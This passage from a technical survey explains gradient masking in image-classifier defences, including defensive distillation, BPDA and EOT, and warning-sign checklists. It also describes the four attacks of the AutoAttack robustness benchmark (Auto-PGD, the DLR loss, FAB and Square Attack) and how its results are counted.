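Croce and Hein's other runs on this model let us distinguish saturation from a poor search. They tried PGD with and without momentum at three step sizes, and the model's accuracy was exactly 78.94% under all six versions. When they replaced cross-entropy with the Carlini-Wagner loss, accuracy under the same six versions fell to between 40.2% and 42.3%. The step size made little difference, and the change of loss accounted for nearly the whole gap. A second CIFAR-10 model, by Pang and colleagues, kept about 86% accuracy under PGD with cross-entropy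 but less than 2% with the Carlini-Wagner loss.

The Carlini-Wagner loss avoids the problem because it takes the difference between two logits without converting them to probabilities. It still depends on the logits' scale, so an extreme rescaling could in principle disrupt it too. The DLR loss in AutoAttack removes that dependence.

### Defensive distillation

Defensive distillation was an early case of this saturation. *Non-Determinism in Neural Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes it as using distillation less for compression than to make the output change less when the image changes slightly. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) proposed the defence in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*. It works as follows:

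1. Train a network whose logits are divided by a constant $T$, the temperature, before they become probabilities.
2. Record the probabilities that this network gives to each training image.
3. Train a second network of the same architecture to reproduce those probabilities, again dividing its logits by $T$.
4. Use the second network to classify new images, without dividing by $T$.

The second network isn't smaller than the first, so nothing is compressed. The last step causes the saturation because, during training, the network learns logits about $T$ times larger than usual to make up for the division by $T$. With $T=100$, a margin that is 1.1 after the division in training is 110 when the network is in use.

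Papernot and colleagues reported that defensive distillation cut the success rate of their attack from 95% to less than 0.5% on one network. They attributed this to the defence shrinking the gradients by a factor of $10^{30}$. A year later, Papernot and McDaniel (2016) reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that it also stopped FGSM. We would expect both results from saturation, whether or not the model is robust.

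In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) examined why the original attack failed against distilled networks. That attack picks pixels one pair at a time and turns them fully on or off, aiming for a chosen wrong class. As published, it uses gradients of the logits and weights all logits equally. But raising a logit from −100 to −90 leaves that class's probability at practically zero, so the attack may reject a useful pixel because of a side effect that doesn't matter. Distillation makes this worse by enlarging the logits. The sum of their absolute values averaged 5.8 on an ordinary MNIST network and 482 on a distilled one. Papernot and colleagues told Carlini and Wagner that they had instead used gradients of the probabilities against distilled networks, and those gradients vanish.

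The main fix was to divide the logits by $T$ again before computing the probabilities and their gradients. With that and two smaller changes, the attack reached the chosen wrong class on 96.4% of images, altering 4.7% of the pixels on average. On an ordinary network, the same attack succeeded 86% of the time and altered more pixels. Carlini and Wagner acknowledge that this comparison is not entirely fair because they had tuned the attack for distilled networks, but it provides no evidence that distillation helped.

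The Carlini-Wagner attack doesn't need to know $T$, because its loss uses logits directly. It succeeded on every image that Carlini and Wagner tried against distilled networks. They also broke the defence without using its gradients, by making high-confidence adversarial examples on an undefended network and feeding them to the distilled one. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) proposes a revised version of the defence, accepts that attackers can evade the original, and lists the original among the mechanisms that lead to gradient masking.

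### Ballot readers with zero gradients

Saturation can also occur in undefended models. Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, trained ordinary classifiers to detect whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a ballot. The task is easy, and the models became extremely confident. When they ran PGD on a ResNet-20 trained on clearly blank and clearly filled bubbles, the first gradient was exactly zero for all 500 filled bubbles and all 500 blank ones. A small convolutional network gave zero gradients for all 500 filled bubbles but none of the blank ones, and a linear classifier gave no zero gradients for either.

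The researchers traced the zero gradients to floating-point arithmetic by comparing two similar images. On one, ResNet-20's logits were 49.2 and −48.6, a margin of about 98, and the gradient was zero. On the other, they were 18.5 and −18.1, a margin of about 37, and the gradient was nonzero. A margin of 98 is slightly below the theoretical limit of 104, but it gives the wrong class a probability of about $3\times10^{-43}$, which the 32-bit format can represent only with reduced accuracy. Software that rounds such numbers to zero loses the gradient once the margin reaches about 87.

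The choice of loss had a large effect on measured robustness. For a ResNet-20 whose training data also included ambiguous marks, robustness at a budget of 8/255 was 30.4% under Auto-PGD on cross-entropy and 0% under Auto-PGD on the difference between the two logits. For the ResNet-20 trained only on clear bubbles, robustness at 8/255 was 100% under both losses, so this model may really have been hard to fool at that budget. At larger budgets, its measured robustness stayed at 100% with cross-entropy but eventually fell to 0% with the logit difference.

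Mahmood and colleagues believe they were the first to observe this in classifiers without a defence. They also warn that a faster number format, which PyTorch uses by default for convolutions on Nvidia chips, can make zeros more common. Low precision needs particular care when the model is compressed. If an evaluator computes the probabilities in 16-bit half precision, the smallest positive number is about $6\times10^{-8}$, and the wrong class's probability becomes zero at a margin of about 17 instead of 104. Double precision would raise that margin to about 745, but Mahmood and colleagues didn't test it.

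### Shattered, stochastic and vanishing gradients

Confident logits are only one source of gradient masking. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) described three others that result from how a defence is designed, and developed a way around each.

**Shattered gradients** are missing or wrong because the model contains a step that can't usefully be differentiated. For example, a defence might round each pixel to the nearest tenth before classification, so 0.47 and 0.48 both become 0.5. The gradient is zero because a small change to the pixel has no effect on the output, but a slightly larger change could still fool the model.

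The remedy is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real model forwards, rounding included, and replaces the rounding with something smooth only when computing the gradient. If $g$ is the rounding step and $g(x)\approx x$, the simplest replacement treats $g$ as if it did nothing:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_z f(z)\big|_{z=g(x)}.$$

In the example, the network receives 0.5, and the attacker computes the gradient at 0.5 and applies it to the original 0.47. The gradient is slightly wrong at each iteration, so BPDA often needs more iterations, but the errors tend to average out. The attack works much worse or not at all if the smooth replacement is also used in the forward pass, because the attacker is then fooling a different model. Networks that round their activations, including binary ones, contain steps of the same kind.

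**Stochastic gradients** come from defences that make random choices for each image, such as resizing it by a random amount. A gradient computed for one random choice may be a poor guide to the next. Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over $k$ random choices $t_1,\dots,t_k$ before each step:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_t\big[f(t(x))\big] \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\nabla_x f(t_j(x)).$$

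Averaging $k$ samples divides the random error by $\sqrt{k}$, so 25 samples cut it to a fifth but take 25 times the computation. Athalye and colleagues found 10 samples enough against stochastic activation pruning, which randomly sets activations to zero.

**Vanishing or exploding gradients** arise when a defence runs a long loop of calculations before it classifies the image. Defense-GAN, for example, searches for the nearest image that a generative model can produce, and classifies that instead. Differentiating through the search gives unusable gradients. The attacker can instead reparameterise the problem by writing the image as $x = h(z)$, where $h$ produces only images that the loop leaves unchanged. The attacker then searches over $z$ and doesn't need to differentiate through the loop.

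Athalye and colleagues applied these methods to nine defences that ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, had accepted in 2018. All nine claimed robustness to white-box attacks without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on masked gradients. The attacks broke six completely and one partly, each within the threat model that its own paper had set. For four of the defences, the original papers' figures allow a comparison:

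| Defence | Main obstacle | Remedy | Robust accuracy in the original paper | Under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding (pixels as strings of ones and zeros) | Shattered gradients | BPDA | 50% | 0% |
| Input transformations | Shattered gradients, some random | BPDA and EOT | Over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic gradients | EOT | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend (restores a likely image before classifying) | Vanishing gradients | BPDA | 46% | 9% |

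Random resizing, for example, is a defense whose designers underestimated how widely an attacker could search. They tested an attack on a small set of fixed resizing patterns and dismissed a broader one as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues carried out the broader attack using Expectation over Transformation (EOT), and it still worked when they counted only adversarial examples that fooled the model ten times out of ten.

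The attacks on Defense-GAN only partly succeeded. Reparameterisation produced adversarial examples that would defeat a perfect version of the defence, but the defence's actual search is imperfect and altered them enough to make the attack fail. BPDA then succeeded on 45% of images. The remaining 55% is another upper bound on robustness, and part of it comes from the defence's inaccuracy.

The two defences that didn't mask gradients were both forms of adversarial training, and the new attacks couldn't reduce their claimed accuracy. Adding a masking defence to adversarial training could make a network less robust. A thermometer-encoded network with adversarial training had a reported robust accuracy of 80%, but BPDA reduced it to 30%, well below the 47% of ordinary adversarial training, probably because its designers had trained it against a weaker attack. These nine papers, all from one conference,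 show that careful authors and reviewers can miss masking, but not how common it is today.

### Warning signs

Some results cannot occur if every attack is working properly, so they show that an attack has failed even when no one has found a better one. Athalye and colleagues list five such results, which overlap enough to explain in three groups.

**A black-box attack beats a white-box attack.** A white-box attacker can also run any black-box attack, so a gradient attack that does worse is following misleading gradients or has poor settings. In the thermometer encoding paper, the white-box attack left 80% accuracy, while adversarial examples copied from another model left 67%. A related sign of these problems is that random sampling within the budget finds errors that a gradient attack misses.

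When an attack that estimates gradients from the model's outputs beats PGD, the model may still be sound and PGD's settings poor. Mosbach and colleagues tested this kind of attack, SPSA. On logit squeezing, it left 54.1% accuracy, compared with 70.6% for default PGD. But SPSA also beat default PGD on the adversarially trained MNIST model, where it left 92.9% accuracy and PGD left 95.2%. After tuning, PGD left 92.7%, slightly less than SPSA.

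Adding steps doesn't help a PGD attack that is stuck. PGD can take the same single large step as FGSM and stop, so with many steps it should find at least as many errors. If FGSM finds more, PGD has probably become stuck. Comparing two long PGD runs is a much weaker test, because the error rate levels off both when the search has finished and when it is stuck.

**A single attack can miss adversarial examples even with a larger budget.** Every change allowed at a small budget is also allowed at a larger one, so robust accuracy can only fall or stay level as $\varepsilon$ grows. With no limit on $\varepsilon$ (255/255), it should reach 0%, because the attacker can replace any image with one from another class. But when Mahmood and colleagues attacked one ballot-reading model using cross-entropy loss, its measured robust accuracy rose from 16.8% at 4/255 to 64.7% at 16/255, and was still 64.4%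 at 255/255.

An attack can fail without producing any of these signs. Each sign comes from comparing attacks, and the comparisons can look normal if all the attacks are weak for the same reason. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) includes such a case, a CIFAR-10 defence called Feature Scatter. At 8/255, its accuracy was 71.5% under FGSM, 67.5% under PGD and 67.0% under SPSA. Accuracy under PGD fell with a larger budget and reached 0% with no limit. These results look normal apart from the half-point difference between SPSA and PGD, which is too small to mean anything, yet AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 39.0%.

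In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) presented a counterexample to the whole list. Athalye and colleagues had warned that the list might be incomplete, but several papers had begun to treat the absence of all five signs as proof that a defence didn't depend on masking. Popovic and colleagues chose parametric noise injection, which adds random noise inside the network. Its designers had reported that it showed none of the five signs. Popovic and colleagues used adversarial training at 4/255 to train a ResNet-50 with and without the noise on 100 ImageNet classes.

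Under ordinary PGD, the noise appeared to raise robust accuracy from 50.94% to 60.60%. When Popovic and colleagues averaged each gradient over 25 samples, the noisy network's accuracy fell to 44.50%, below that of the network without noise. The checklist may have failed to detect this because a noisy gradient still points roughly the right way, so PGD makes progress with more steps and larger budgets, as it should, but less than it could. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding EOT to the checklist, but accept that some masking would still go undetected.

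### Attempts to measure masking

Most of the warning signs are yes-or-no tests, and several require attacks that take a lot of computation. Gomes proposed measuring the degree of masking instead. One of his metrics is the average length of the loss gradient. He had plotted the loss along the gradient's direction and found that in masked models it rose sharply close to the image and then fell again, so he expected masked models to have long gradients. That fits the models he studied, many of which had learned to resist one-step attacks. But the metric would mislead an evaluator testing a saturated model, whose gradients have a length close to zero.

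A second metric compares the direction of the gradient at the original image with the direction in which PGD ends up. If $u$ and $v$ are the two changes, their cosine similarity is

$$\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|_2\,\|v\|_2},$$

which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A low value means that the first gradient was a poor guide. However, PGD's endpoint is only a stand-in for the worst permitted change. If PGD has failed as well, the two directions may agree and both be wrong.

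More recent tools try to screen models automatically before running a full attack suite. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) combines a test of whether an attack has reached a point where the gradient offers no further improvement with a fast score based on how well the network separates its classes internally. Talluri reports that 92% of the configurations the tool flagged did have masked gradients. That figure doesn't measure how many models with masked gradients the tool missed, and those are the models whose robustness would be overestimated. Talluri also cites Li and colleagues (2025), who showed that TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training, can mask gradients under some training settings. Even a model with a well-tested defence may therefore need to be tested with attacks that don't all depend on the same gradient.

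## The four attacks in AutoAttack

Croce and Hein assembled AutoAttack from four attacks that search in different ways, because a model that withstands one kind of search may fail against another. Two use Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically, with different losses. FAB (fast adaptive boundary) looks for the smallest change that causes an error. Square Attack tries random changes and uses only the scores the model returns. The attacks run in the order shown in the table, and Croce and colleagues explain that each one receives only the images the earlier ones failed to break.

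| Attack | Goal | Runs per image | Passes for an image that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD on cross-entropy | Any error within the budget | 1 | 200 |
| Targeted Auto-PGD on the DLR loss | An error within the budget, aiming at one class at a time | 9 | 1,800 |
| Targeted FAB | The smallest change that causes an error | 9 | About 2,700 |
| Square Attack | Any error within the budget, using scores alone | 1 | 5,000 |

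An image that withstands all four attacks takes about 9,700 passes, compared with 400,000 for the longest Carlini-Wagner setting described earlier. Images that an early attack succeeds on take far fewer. Melis and colleagues measured an average of about 6,700 passes per image on one robust CIFAR-10 model.

### Auto-PGD

Auto-PGD starts with steps large enough to cross the whole permitted range and halves them when the loss stops improving. In the $\ell_\infty$ norm, each iteration computes

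$$z^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big),$$

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^t + 0.75\,(z^{t+1} - x^t) + 0.25\,(x^t - x^{t-1})\Big).$$

The point $z^{t+1}$ is where an ordinary PGD step would end. Auto-PGD moves three quarters of the way there and adds a momentum term equal to a quarter of its previous move. The step size $\alpha$ starts at $2\varepsilon$.

Suppose a pixel had the value 100 in the original image and $\varepsilon = 8$, so it can range from 92 to 108. The last iteration moved it from 100 to 104, and its gradient is now negative. A step of 16 would take it to 88, which the projection brings back to 92. The new value is $104 + 0.75\times(-12) + 0.25\times 4 = 96$. Ordinary PGD with the same step size would have moved it to 92.

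Auto-PGD decides whether to halve the step size at fixed checkpoints. In a run of $N$ iterations, they fall at $p_jN$, rounded up, where $p_0 = 0$, $p_1 = 0.22$ and

$$p_{j+1} = p_j + \max\big(p_j - p_{j-1} - 0.03,\; 0.06\big).$$

Each interval is therefore 3% of the run shorter than the one before, down to a minimum of 6%. With 100 iterations, the intervals are 22, 19, 16, 13, 10, 7, 6 and 6, which puts the checkpoints at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each checkpoint, the attack halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

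1. Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. At iteration 22, that means fewer than 17 of the 22 steps.
2. The attack didn't halve the step size at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far hasn't risen since then.

The second condition detects cycles. If the loss repeatedly rises through the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and then drops back to 1, three steps in four raise it, so the first condition may never apply even though the attack is making no progress.

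After halving the step size, Auto-PGD returns to the point with the highest loss so far and continues from there. Smaller steps search a smaller area, so it makes sense to start them from the best point. With a perturbation budget of 8/255, if the attack halves the step at every checkpoint, the step is 16/255 for the first 22 iterations, 2/255 after iteration 57 and 0.125/255 after iteration 93.

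The checkpoints depend on the length of the run, so a run of 1,000 iterations behaves differently from the start than a run of 100. The longer run explores with large steps for at least 220 iterations. Croce and Hein found that its loss rises more slowly but ends higher.

Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD on 43 models. The six versions used three step sizes, each with and without momentum, and every attack had 100 iterations and five starts. Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 models with cross-entropy and on 37 with the Carlini-Wagner loss. The exceptions were mainly models with masked gradients, where PGD did best with a constant step size of $2\varepsilon$. The average gain was small. With cross-entropy, average robust accuracy was 54.00% under Auto-PGD and 54.84% under the fixed-step version that won most often. The main benefit is that the evaluator no longer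 has to guess a step size for each new model.

The first attack in AutoAttack is a single run of Auto-PGD on cross-entropy. This loss can saturate on confident models, but Croce and Hein kept it because it is widely used and gave the best results on models that make random choices. Maximising cross-entropy keeps lowering the probability of the correct class even after the model misclassifies the input, so the error is more likely to persist when the model makes a different random choice.

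### The difference of logits ratio loss

The second attack replaces cross-entropy with a loss that Croce and Hein designed to be unaffected by the scale of the logits. Write $f_{(1)} \ge f_{(2)} \ge f_{(3)} \ge \dots$ for the logits in descending order. The plain difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss is

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x', y) = -\,\frac{f_y(x') - \max_{i\ne y} f_i(x')}{f_{(1)}(x') - f_{(3)}(x')}.$$

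The numerator is the margin from the Carlini-Wagner loss, and the denominator is the gap between the largest and third-largest logits. If the logits are 5, 3 and 1 and the first class is correct, the loss is $-(5-3)/(5-1) = -0.5$. Multiplying the logits by 100 gives $-(500-300)/(500-100)$, which is still −0.5. Adding a constant to every logit doesn't change the loss either, because the constant cancels in both differences.

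| Loss to maximise | Logits 5, 3, 1 | Logits 500, 300, 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.143 | 0 in 32-bit arithmetic |
| Carlini-Wagner | −2 | −200 |
| DLR | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Cross-entropy has no usable gradient for the larger set, as in the logit rescaling test. The Carlini-Wagner loss still works there, and on average it did about as well as DLR in fixed-step PGD. But on the individual models that Croce and Hein tested, it was up to 21 points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better.

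The DLR loss lies between −1 and 0 while the model is right and becomes positive only when the model makes an error. For example, if the correct class is listed first, logits of 5, 3 and 1 give a loss of −0.5, while logits of 3, 5 and 1 give $-(3-5)/(5-1) = 0.5$. However, the loss can also rise without the model getting closer to an error. Lowering the third logit in the first case from 1 to −3 raises the loss from −0.5 to −0.25, although the correct class still leads by 2. Croce and Hein consider the denominator useful because it favours points where the two highest classes are nearly tied and the third lies below them.

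The plain loss needs at least three classes because it uses the third logit. With only two classes, using the second logit instead would make the numerator and denominator equal, fixing the loss at −1 for every correctly classified image. The two-class ballot readers discussed earlier therefore need a different loss, such as the difference between their two logits.

The standard version of AutoAttack uses a targeted form, which tries to raise one chosen wrong class $k$ above the correct one:

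$$\mathrm{DLR}_k(x', y) = -\,\frac{f_y(x') - f_k(x')}{f_{(1)}(x') - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(f_{(3)}(x') + f_{(4)}(x')\big)}.$$

With logits 5, 3, 1 and 0, the loss is −0.44 when the target is the second class and −0.89 when it is the third. The denominator includes the fourth logit because the plain denominator would fail whenever the target was the third class. The loss would then be $-(5-1)/(5-1) = -1$, and would stay at −1 as long as the order of the classes didn't change. The targeted loss therefore needs at least four classes.

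AutoAttack runs this attack nine times, once for each of the nine wrong classes that score highest on the original image. That covers every wrong class on CIFAR-10 but only nine of 999 on ImageNet. An untargeted attack pushes the image toward whichever wrong class currently scores highest, and may spend its whole run on one that never overtakes the correct class. On Kim and Wang's CIFAR-10 model, five untargeted runs on the DLR loss left a robust accuracy of 48.41%, while nine targeted runs left 35.93%. The targeted attack also had more passes, which may explain part of the gain, but it did better on 35 of the 36 models that Croce and Hein tested on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. On MNIST, the untargeted attack usually did better. Croce and Hein accepted this because Square Attack was stronger than either on that dataset.

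### FAB

FAB is a minimum-norm attack, like Carlini-Wagner, but it has no constant $c$ to search for and no step size. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2019) bases it on the geometry of the decision boundary, the surface where the model switches from one class to another.

Let $m(x') = f_y(x') - f_k(x')$ be the margin between the correct class and a target class $k$. The boundary between them is the set of points where $m$ is zero. It is usually curved, so FAB replaces it with a flat approximation based on the gradient at the current point $x^t$:

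$$m(x^t) + \nabla m(x^t)\cdot(z - x^t) = 0.$$

The points $z$ that satisfy this equation form a hyperplane. In the $\ell_\infty$ norm, its distance from the current point is

$$\frac{|m(x^t)|}{\sum_i |\nabla m(x^t)_i|}.$$

If the margin is 2 and the absolute values of the gradient entries add up to 100, the hyperplane is 0.02 away, or about 5/255. For the $\ell_2$ norm, the margin is divided by the Euclidean length of the gradient instead. Multiplying all logits by 100 multiplies the margin and the gradient by 100, so the distance stays the same.

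If the boundary really were flat, one step would find the closest adversarial example. Since it isn't, FAB repeats the following steps:

1. It computes the change $\delta^t$ that takes the current point to the nearest point on the hyperplane, and the change $\delta_0^t$ that does the same for the original image $x$. Both must end at valid pixel values.
2. It combines the two results, going 5% too far so that the new point is more likely to cross the true boundary:

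$$x^{t+1} = (1-\lambda)\big(x^t + 1.05\,\delta^t\big) + \lambda\big(x + 1.05\,\delta_0^t\big).$$

3. It clips the new point to valid pixel values. If the model misclassifies the point, FAB records it if it is the closest adversarial example so far, then moves a tenth of the way back towards the original image and continues from there.

The weight $\lambda$ keeps the search close to the original image. It grows with the current point's distance from the hyperplane, up to a maximum of 0.1. DeepFool, the older attack that FAB most resembles, has no such weight and stops at the first misclassified point it reaches, so that point is often further from the original image than necessary.

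After the last iteration, FAB looks for a closer adversarial example on the straight line between the original image and the best one found. Suppose the correct class leads by 2 at the original image and trails by 0.5 at an adversarial example 10/255 away. If this margin changed evenly along the line, it would reach zero at 8/255. FAB tests that point and repeats the calculation, using three forward passes in total. AutoAttack counts the image as broken if the final distance is within $\varepsilon$.

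FAB is insensitive to the scale of the logits, which matters on saturated models. On a CIFAR-10 model by Pang and colleagues (2020), PGD on cross-entropy lowered robust accuracy from 90.2% to 2.5%, but only after Croce and Hein divided the logits by a million and chose the better of two step sizes. FAB lowered robust accuracy to 0.3% on the original model, with no rescaling or tuning.

The original FAB considers every wrong class at each iteration and moves towards the nearest hyperplane. This requires the gradient of every logit, which takes too much computation and memory with the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. The targeted version in AutoAttack fixes one target class $k$ for each run and needs only the gradient of one logit difference, so the work per run doesn't depend on the number of classes. It uses the same nine target classes as the DLR attack, and any misclassification counts as a success,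 even if the predicted class isn't the target.

### Square Attack

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) introduces an attack that needs only the model's scores. It uses random search, proposing a random change and keeping it only if the margin between the correct class and the highest-scoring wrong class shrinks. Each proposal takes one forward pass, called a query, and the attack stops as soon as the model makes an error.

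In the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the search works as follows:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, shifting each colour channel in each stripe by either $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$ at random.
2. Choose a square at a random position. For each colour channel, add either $2\varepsilon$ or $-2\varepsilon$ to every pixel in the square, then clip the result to the permitted range.
3. Query the model and keep the new image if its margin is smaller than the best so far.
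4. Repeat from step 2, with smaller squares as the search goes on.

Adding or subtracting $2\varepsilon$ and then clipping moves a pixel to the top or bottom of its allowed range, wherever in that range it started. The attack therefore uses the full budget for every pixel except those that reach 0 or 1 first. Andriushchenko and colleagues chose this design because successful $\ell_\infty$ attacks usually end with most pixels at an edge of their range.

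The squares work well against convolutional networks, whose first layer passes small filters over the image. A change affects a filter most when it covers the filter's whole window. With 3×3 filters, a 6×6 square contains 16 complete windows, while rectangles of the same area contain fewer: 14 for 4×9 and 10 for 3×12. Andriushchenko and colleagues proved that, for a given area, an approximately square shape always contains the most complete windows. On a normally trained ImageNet network, the attack needed 73 queries on average with squares, 93 with rectangles and 339 when it scattered the same number of changed pixels at random.

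AutoAttack starts with squares that cover 80% of the image and allows 5,000 queries. The area of the squares halves after 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 queries. On a 32×32 CIFAR-10 image, their sides shrink from 29 pixels to 4. Croce and Hein took this schedule from a 10,000-query search without rescaling it to 5,000, so AutoAttack stops before the last two halvings, which would have reduced the sides to 2 pixels.

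The $\ell_2$ version can't change each pixel independently, because all pixels share one budget. It picks two square windows, removes the existing change from one and uses the freed budget to change the other.

Square Attack doesn't compute gradients, so it still works when a defence masks them. Andriushchenko and colleagues ran it on the two logit defences that had required so many PGD restarts on MNIST. A single run of up to 20,000 queries left a robust accuracy of 6.1% for clean logit pairing and 2.6% for logit squeezing. PGD had needed 10,000 starts to reach similar figures. On most adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models, however, gradients are informative, and Square Attack's random search does worse than gradient-based attacks. In Croce and Hein's tests on the network of Mądry and colleagues, Square Attack left a robust accuracy of 53.10%, while the targeted DLR attack left 44.28%.

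### Counting the images that survive

AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. If $\delta_a(x_i)$ is the change that attack $a$ finds for image $x_i$, the reported robust accuracy is

$$R_{\text{AA}}(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\min_{a}\;\mathbf{1}\Big[\arg\max_c f_c\big(x_i + \delta_a(x_i)\big) = y_i\Big].$$

The minimum is 0 as soon as one attack succeeds, which makes this a worst-case count. One of the CIFAR-10 models that Croce and Hein tested, by Wang and Zhang (2019), had a clean accuracy of 92.80% and the following results at 8/255:

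| Attack | Robust accuracy | Surviving images out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD on cross-entropy | 59.09% | 5,909 |
| Targeted Auto-PGD on DLR | 33.61% | 3,361 |
| Targeted FAB | 31.19% | 3,119 |
| Square Attack | 64.22% | 6,422 |
| All four together | 29.35% | 2,935 |

FAB was the strongest single attack, but the other three succeeded on 184 images where it failed. Wang and Zhang had reported 58.6%, close to the result of the cross-entropy attack alone. Averaging the results of the four attacks would give 47.0%, which is not a useful figure because a real attacker can use whichever method works on each image. Croce and colleagues list such averaging among the faults of DEEPSEC, an earlier benchmark.

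The figures in the table come from running every attack on the full test set. A normal run applies the attacks in sequence and skips images that an earlier attack has already broken, which saves computation without changing what counts as a success. The accuracy that the software logs after each attack is therefore cumulative. If it falls by only 0.1 points after FAB, that doesn't mean FAB is weak against this model, because FAB ran only on the images that both Auto-PGD attacks had failed to break.

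### Where each attack fails

Each attack in the ensemble fails badly on some model that another one breaks. The cross-entropy loss saturates on overconfident models, but DLR and FAB are unaffected by the size of the logits. FAB follows the decision boundary closely, so it works poorly when the gradients of the logits are misleading. On a model by Chan and colleagues (2020), FAB left a robust accuracy of 58.13% and Square Attack left 71.43%, while the targeted DLR attack left 0.53%.

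The DLR attack was the most reliable of the four. Croce and Hein measured how far each attack fell behind the best single attack on each model. The largest shortfall was under 12 percentage points for DLR, compared with 59 for FAB, 70 for Square Attack and 89 for cross-entropy. DLR's largest shortfall was on a defence by Xiao and colleagues (2020) that makes the model's output jump abruptly as the image changes. The model's accuracy was 32.34% under the DLR attack and 20.44% under Square Attack, while FAB found no adversarial examples.

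This diversity has a limit, because three of the four attacks use the gradients of the logits and tend to fail together when those gradients carry no information. That leaves only Square Attack, which has 5,000 queries and a single start. On the model by Xiao and colleagues, the four attacks together reduced robust accuracy to 18.50%, but it fell to 7.40% when Croce and colleagues gave Square Attack 30 starts. They treat a large improvement from Square Attack over the gradient attacks as a warning that the measured robust accuracy may still be too high, and AutoAttack now flags such cases.

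### The versions

The standard version didn't always consist of the four attacks described here. According to the documentation of the public code, *AutoAttack* (Croce and Hein, 2020), the targeted forms of the DLR attack and FAB replaced the untargeted ones in August 2020. Figures that papers published before then may come from a somewhat different set of attacks. The software offers three ready-made versions:

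| Version | Attacks |
|---|---|
| Standard | Auto-PGD on cross-entropy (one run), targeted Auto-PGD on DLR (nine targets), targeted FAB (nine targets), Square Attack (5,000 queries) |
| Plus | The standard attacks, with five restarts for cross-entropy, as well as untargeted Auto-PGD on DLR and untargeted FAB with five restarts each |
| Rand | Untargeted Auto-PGD on cross-entropy and on DLR, with each gradient averaged over 20 samples |

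The plus version takes more computation and is useful where untargeted attacks do better, as they often do on MNIST. A custom option lets the evaluator choose the attacks and their settings. Anyone reporting an "AutoAttack" result should therefore state which version they used, particularly if they shortened the list of attacks to save time. Since March 2021, the software has also covered the $\ell_1$ norm, which limits the sum of all the changes to an image.

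The rand version is for models that make random choices when they classify an image. It uses expectation over transformation, averaging 20 gradients before each step, so its two attacks take about 8,000 passes per image. It omits FAB because FAB returns points on or very near the boundary, where a slightly different random choice can restore the correct class. On one randomised CIFAR-10 model, robust accuracy was 63.07% under FAB alone, compared with 9.92% under the ensemble. In their original tests of randomised models, Croce and Hein also used a modified Square Attack, which kept a change only if it reduced the average loss over 20 forward passes. The rand version also omits this attack, so it relies entirely on gradients.

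The evaluator has to choose the right version, and some models don't suit any of them. RobustBench excludes models with random components, models whose gradients are mostly zero and models that run an optimisation loop before classifying an image. Croce and colleagues explain that no standard attack has proved reliable for these designs. Rounding, for example, can give a compressed network zero gradients.

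### What "parameter-free" means

Croce and Hein call AutoAttack parameter-free because the user doesn't have to tune it. The user supplies the model, the images with their correct classes, the norm and the budget. Everything else is fixed: the 100 iterations, the momentum weight, the 75% threshold, the checkpoints, the nine targets, the 5,000 queries and the size of the first square. In their tests of deterministic models, Croce and Hein used the same values for every dataset, model and norm. Fixed settings make results from different papers easier to compare and prevent researchers from making their defences look good by choosing weak settings.

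The fixed values may not be the best ones for a particular model. The attacks' developers used different values for different tasks. Andriushchenko and colleagues started with squares covering 5% of the image on ImageNet, 30% on the logit defences and 80% on adversarially trained MNIST models, while AutoAttack uses 80% for everything. In the original FAB experiments, the search overshot the boundary by 5% on CIFAR-10 and by 30% on a reduced version of ImageNet.

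A recent result shows that the settings of Auto-PGD leave room for improvement too. Al-Najjar and Jelasity (2026), in *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, used cross-entropy for the initial gradient and the plain DLR loss for the rest of the run. They also tried a second variant, which adds a few preliminary steps away from a low-scoring class. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model at 8/255, they obtained these results:

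| Auto-PGD attack | Robust accuracy | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, cross-entropy | 70.28% | 272 |
| Untargeted, DLR | 68.23% | 276 |
| Untargeted, cross-entropy then DLR | 67.67% | 276 |
| The same with preliminary steps | 67.44% | 275 |
| Targeted, DLR | 67.29% | 1,938 |

The improved untargeted attack came within 0.15 points of the targeted one in a seventh of the time. Running both together gave a robust accuracy of 67.25%, only 0.04 points below the targeted attack alone. On this model, the fixed settings waste computation but hardly raise the measured robust accuracy. They matter much more for the model by Xiao and colleagues, where extra starts for Square Attack lowered robust accuracy by 11 points.

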